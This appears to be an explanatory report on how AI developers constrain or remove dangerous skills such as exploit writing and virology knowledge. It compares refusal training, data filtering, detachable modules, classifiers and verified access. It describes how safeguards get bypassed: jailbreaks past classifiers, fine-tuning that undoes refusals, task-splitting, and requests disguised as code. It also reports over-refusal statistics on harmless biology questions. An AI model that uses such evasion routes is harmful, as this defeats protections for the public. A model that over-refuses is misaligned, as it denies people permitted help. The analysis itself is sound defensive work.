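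Detaching a GRAM module removes the skill, unlike detaching a safety adapter, which exposes it. A developer could therefore publish a model's weights without the modules. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named GRAM as a promising way to make such releases safer. But someone who stole the complete weights would get the modules too.

Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and says it isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has tested the method on a model as large as the leading ones. Roland and colleagues don't know what happens when a developer trains the model further to follow instructions or refuse requests. That training might keep the core and modules separate, or it might give the core some of the skills stored in the modules.

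### How much stays in the core

GRAM's results look weaker than those of token filtering. Rathi and Radford measured 1/7,000 for token filtering, which would be a compute ratio of about 0.00014, while the reported ratios for subjects removed with GRAM are mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The two measures aren't identical, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

The labels are a more likely cause. Roland and colleagues labelled whole collections of text, so their virology data was papers from a biomedical archive. Their general web text presumably still included many pages about viruses, and the core could learn from all of them. Rathi and Radford instead looked for medical tokens in every document. GRAM did as well as filtering in its own experiments, but the filter there was lenient, and better labels might improve both methods.

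Better labels would help less when the unwanted skill depends on knowledge the developer wants to keep. Virology, for example, overlaps with the biology behind vaccines. Anthropic says some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without specialised knowledge.

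Exploit writing is hard to keep out of a model or confine to a detachable part because much of the skill may come from programming and general reasoning. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems, and the tests measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could find a flaw or write an exploit. With the module off, the core still has what it learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code.

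Claude Opus 5's results suggest how far a model can get without training aimed at cyber tasks. It nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. A developer could filter security papers and published exploits out of the pretraining data, which might widen the gap between the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them. But the developer couldn't remove the understanding of code that both skills depend on without also removing the model's ability to repair flaws.

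## Choosing between constraint and removal

A company that sells a coding model will probably have to constrain exploit writing rather than remove it. It has more choice about knowledge of dangerous viruses, because filtering training data has kept that knowledge out of fairly small models. The case for each option depends on a few premises, some much stronger than others.

### The case for removal

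The argument for removal has three premises:

- A constrained model still has the skill.
- Some input, or some change to the weights, will bring the skill out.
- For some skills, one success is too many.

If all three hold for a skill, no constraint on it is good enough.

There is strong evidence that a constrained model keeps the skill. In some password-locked models, a single worked example restored most of the hidden performance. An outside classifier leaves the skill in place by design. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its classifiers route those tasks to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still has the same weights as Mythos 5.

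Whether someone will reach the skill depends mainly on their access to the model. People who hold the weights almost certainly can, since training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo a refusal. Success is less certain with a hosted model, which users can reach only through the provider. Anthropic's external bug bounty on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak (one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Even if a working prompt exists, the provider may notice the search before anyone finds it.

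Suppose each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding and q = 5% of getting the attacker's account banned, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + q) = 0.01 / 0.06 ≈ 17%

Without bans, an attacker with unlimited independent tries would eventually succeed. An attacker who has ten accounts and faces bans has a 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%, chance of succeeding at least once. The protection from bans therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open another account.

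The claim that one success is too many applies to only some skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that severe risks need a very different approach from most others, because developers can't wait to see them happen before deciding how to respond. This is convincing for a pathogen that spreads between people, but less so for most software exploits, because the software's maker can usually fix the flaw. An attack on a power grid could still do severe damage before then.

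Even a successful jailbreak may not lead to a successful attack. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* divides misuse into three stages, and getting access to a dangerous capability is the first. The attacker may also gain very little from the model's answer, as when Amazon's researchers got past Fable's classifiers and obtained a demonstration that much weaker models could produce too.

Even if all the premises hold, the developer needs a method that removes the skill. Most unlearning methods only hide knowledge, and brief retraining brings it back. Filtering the pretraining data is more robust, but it requires a new pretraining run, and a user can still supply the missing material in the prompt.

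### The case for constraint

The opposing argument has four premises:

- The dangerous skill also has good uses.
- Removing it takes it away from defenders and researchers.
- Much of it comes from general reasoning, which a developer can't cut out.
- A developer can revise a constraint after release.

Anthropic describes all security capabilities as dual use, meaning they can help both attackers and defenders, but not equally. Ransomware, data-wiping programs and sabotage of water or power systems help attackers far more, so a developer who could isolate those skills would lose little by removing them. But security professionals routinely do penetration testing and exploit development. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum points out that the same training data on pathogens can support both vaccine development and attempts to make pathogens more dangerous.

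Defenders have already gained a lot from these skills. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and fixed them in Firefox 150. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare used the same model to combine minor bugs and write code that tested whether attackers could exploit them, so even exploit writing can be a defensive skill.

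Removal deprives defenders of the skill only if they have no other version of the model that keeps it. A developer could train a second model for them or, if GRAM works at full scale, switch on a module that contains the skill. The premise that removal deprives defenders is strongest when a developer can afford only one training run and has no way to separate the skill within it.

Evidence from cybersecurity supports the premise about general reasoning. Opus 5 had no training aimed at cyber tasks, and neither did its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The table shows results with safeguards switched off, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

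| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox 147 | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack challenges completed (%) | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 |

Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5 but far ahead of Opus 4.8. However, the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version in simulated network attacks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. The institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had a foothold, though the simulations had no active defenders.

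Leaving out cyber training didn't stop the skill from growing as the model became more generally capable. But these results don't test filtering. The models presumably read a great deal about security in pretraining, and a model that hadn't might have improved less. The premise is also weaker for skills that depend on specialised facts, which filtering seems better able to keep out.

Constraints are easier to revise than a pretraining run. Within weeks of Amazon's report, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. For Opus 5, Anthropic loosened the rules to let everyone search source code for flaws, and it expected the model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable's. A developer who publishes a model's weights loses this advantage, because nobody can recall or update the copies other people have downloaded.

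### Weighing harm against benefit

A simple inequality brings the two cases together. Let H be the harm that misuse of the skill would cause without safeguards, and B the benefit of its permitted uses. A constraint lets through a fraction l of the harm and blocks a fraction f of the benefit, so its cost is lH + fB. Removal gives up all of B and does some damage C to related skills. It also lets through a fraction r of the harm, because some people will train the skill back in. The constraint costs less when

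(l − r)H < (1 − f)B + C

Suppose B = 100, C = 20, f = 0.2, l = 0.05 and r = 0.01. The right side is 100, so the constraint is better when H is below 2,500, which is 25 times the benefit B.

Suppose the developer publishes the weights. Attackers can strip out the constraint, so l rises to about 1. They can also train the skill back into a model that lacks it, so r might rise to 0.3. Legitimate users can strip out the constraint too, which reduces f to 0. The constraint is then better only if H is below 120/0.7, or about 171. Removal can therefore be the better choice for a published model even if a constraint is better for a hosted model with the same skill and benefit.

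These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate H well for something like an engineered pandemic. But if H is large enough, even a small difference between l and r outweighs everything else. Giving approved users a separate version with the skill reduces the loss of B, which strengthens the case for removing the skill from the version everyone else uses.

### The problem of purpose

A security engineer and a criminal can send the same request for an exploit. In the toy model of refusal, both requests are the same x, so they get the same harm score g(x) and the same answer. A better classifier can't separate them if nothing in the text differs. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in such cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

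If 99 of every 100 people who send such a request are defenders, refusing it turns away 99 defenders for each attacker it stops. Asking users to explain their purpose helps little, because an attacker can give the same explanation as a defender.

Developers therefore look for features of a request that tend to distinguish defenders from attackers. Opus 5's classifiers let users search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, which is how most commercial software is distributed. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule makes mistakes in both directions, since attackers can read open-source code and some defenders have to examine programs whose source they don't have.

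Fable's classifiers are instead meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. This limits how much an attacker gains from the model, though it doesn't reveal a user's purpose either. The threshold for blocking has to change as other models improve.

A user can also hide their purpose by splitting up the task. Someone might ask in separate conversations how a program handles memory, why a certain input makes it crash, and how to automate a series of commands. Each is a normal programming question, so a classifier that sees only one conversation has little basis for blocking it.

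A provider has to look at many requests together to detect this. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that operate across many requests. This retention reduces business customers' privacy and doesn't cover an attacker who divides the work among several companies' models. Anthropic doesn't require the same retention for general access to Opus 5.

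An attacker can also get around removal by splitting a task into parts that each need only ordinary programming, because a model trained on filtered data can do all of them. The attacker gets stuck if any part needs specialised knowledge that the model never learned.

### Classifiers and verified access

The text of a request may not reveal its purpose, so providers add constraints outside the network that can use other information. These include classifiers, which identify what to block, and verified access, which determines which users the blocks apply to.

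Anthropic checks cyber requests to Opus 5 in two stages. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic. When it flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, then added attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because those could enable widespread abuse.

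Using two stages saves computing because the second model, which needs more of it, checks only a small share of the traffic. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. The probe flags 95 of them and 2% of the harmless ones, so the second model checks about 20,100 requests. If it blocks 90 of the 95 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones it checks, the system stops 90% of all harmful requests and only 0.1% of harmless ones. But because harmful requests are so rare, about 1,000 of the system's 1,090 blocks are mistakes.

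Anthropic reduces the effect of these mistakes by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. The probe also isn't completely independent of the model it monitors, because it reads that model's activations. Some disguises, such as writing a request as code, leave only a faint harm signal in those activations, and the second stage doesn't help if the probe never flags the request.

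Verified access makes the rule depend on the user:

- if g(x) ≤ τ_u, output s(x)
- if g(x) > τ_u, refuse

Here τ_u is the threshold for user u. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program raises it for approved defenders by removing blocks on work such as vulnerability research. Businesses can also apply to have the blocks on penetration testing removed. A provider can set the threshold separately for each subject area. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give selected biologists a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

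A provider can also lower the refusal threshold for users it distrusts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to be able to refuse more strictly when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. The adjustable threshold is therefore inside the network, though the decision about whom to flag is made outside it.

Verification is the most direct answer to the problem of purpose, but confirming who someone is doesn't establish what they will do. An approved employee may misuse the model, or a thief may take over the account. Verification also favours people who work for recognised organisations over independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove their work is legitimate.

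### Comparing the options

The table compares the options by who is trying to misuse the model. The entries for filtering and detachable modules are based on experiments with models much smaller than the leading ones.

| Option | Ordinary user | Determined user of a hosted model | Holder of the weights | Cost to permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Usually adequate | From almost none to strong, depending on the model | Weak, since brief training undoes it | Over-refusal and sometimes weaker skills |
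| Steering or a safety adapter | Adequate if well tuned | Partial | None if the user can switch it off | Over-refusal and sometimes much weaker coding |
| Classifiers with verified access | Usually adequate | Strong in the best systems, but never complete | None, since the user can leave them out | Blocked work for unverified users, little for verified ones |
| Unlearning in a finished model | Usually adequate | Partial, since some prompts restore the knowledge | Weak against retraining with most methods | Damage to related subjects |
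| Filtering before training | Strong for specialised knowledge | Strong unless the user supplies the missing material | The best available, but retraining can still restore the skill | Every user loses the subject |
| Detachable module, switched off | Similar to filtering | Similar to filtering, and no prompt can switch it on | Similar to filtering if the module is withheld, none if it is included | Little for approved users, while others lose the subject |

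For a hosted model, good classifiers and verified access protect against misuse by most users while leaving the skill available to those who need it, but they do nothing once someone has the weights. This matters even to a company that never intends to publish its model, because it then relies on keeping the weights secure to prevent a thief from using the skill.

Developers can combine the options, for example by filtering a narrow body of weapons knowledge out of the training data and adding refusals and classifiers for the skills they want to keep. A combination works best when its parts fail for different reasons. A disguised request may get past both refusal training and a probe that reads the same activations, but a jailbreak can't bring out knowledge that the model never learned.

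### What developers did in 2026

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published by the research organisation GovAI on August 28, 2026, identifies five current practices: filtering pretraining data, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Only filtering clearly aims to keep a skill out of the model from the start. A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had reported that developers relied more on measures applied after deployment because they could implement and assess these measures more reliably.

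The leading companies' releases in 2026 fit that pattern. Anthropic did try to "differentially reduce" the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7 during training, but in its April announcement it didn't explain the method or report how well it worked. Opus 4.7 was less skilled at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so comparing the two models can't show how much of the difference came from that training. Anthropic also used the release to test classifiers that it would need before making a stronger model widely available.

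Anthropic left cyber training out of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. This is a weaker measure than reducing a skill, and Anthropic also protected Opus 5 with classifiers.

For Fable 5, released on June 9, Anthropic relied on deliberately broad constraints. Classifiers routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because the company was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for this. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they are a much greater burden for biologists than for most customers.

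Three days after the launch, the US government imposed a much blunter limit. After learning of Amazon's report, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives urged the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that they could slow the people who find and fix flaws. The government lifted them on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The episode shows that an access rule can shut out permitted users when a provider can't verify who is allowed access.

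OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI applies this label to a model that, if suitably equipped, could without human guidance find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported the same day that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

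The public version followed on September 3. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, limited it to defensive tasks such as secure code review, and planned wider access for trusted users in a programme called Daybreak. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in building exploits, so OpenAI was restricting a skill the model had. The company had argued in August that such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. On November 5 it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

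On September 30, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and give access only to selected users (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Restricting the whole model protects against misuse by outsiders without requiring Google to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But people without access lose all of the model's skills, including those nobody considers dangerous.

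### How refusals change after release

Because providers can revise constraints at any time, a test run at launch may soon be out of date. The nonprofit SecureBio tracks these changes with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists. One group of prompts covers hazardous topics that a model should refuse to discuss with the general public, including some that verified researchers should be able to ask about. Another covers harmless biology and borderline questions, which a model should answer.

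In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and near-boundary questions on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. Anthropic had made the model considerably more useful to biologists with almost no loss of protection on this test. The model still failed to answer more than two-fifths of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask.

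xAI's Grok 4.7 had a very different balance. It answered about 97% to 99% of the harmless questions throughout, but its refusals of hazardous ones fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later. In earlier testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 46% to 74%.

SecureBio attributes the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok to changes in how often the providers' systems blocked requests before the model could answer. Gemini's refusals shifted from replies written by the model to blocks by a classifier outside the model. In all three cases, the provider seems to have changed what users could get from the model without changing the model. Someone who measures only the replies could mistake this for a gain or loss of skill.
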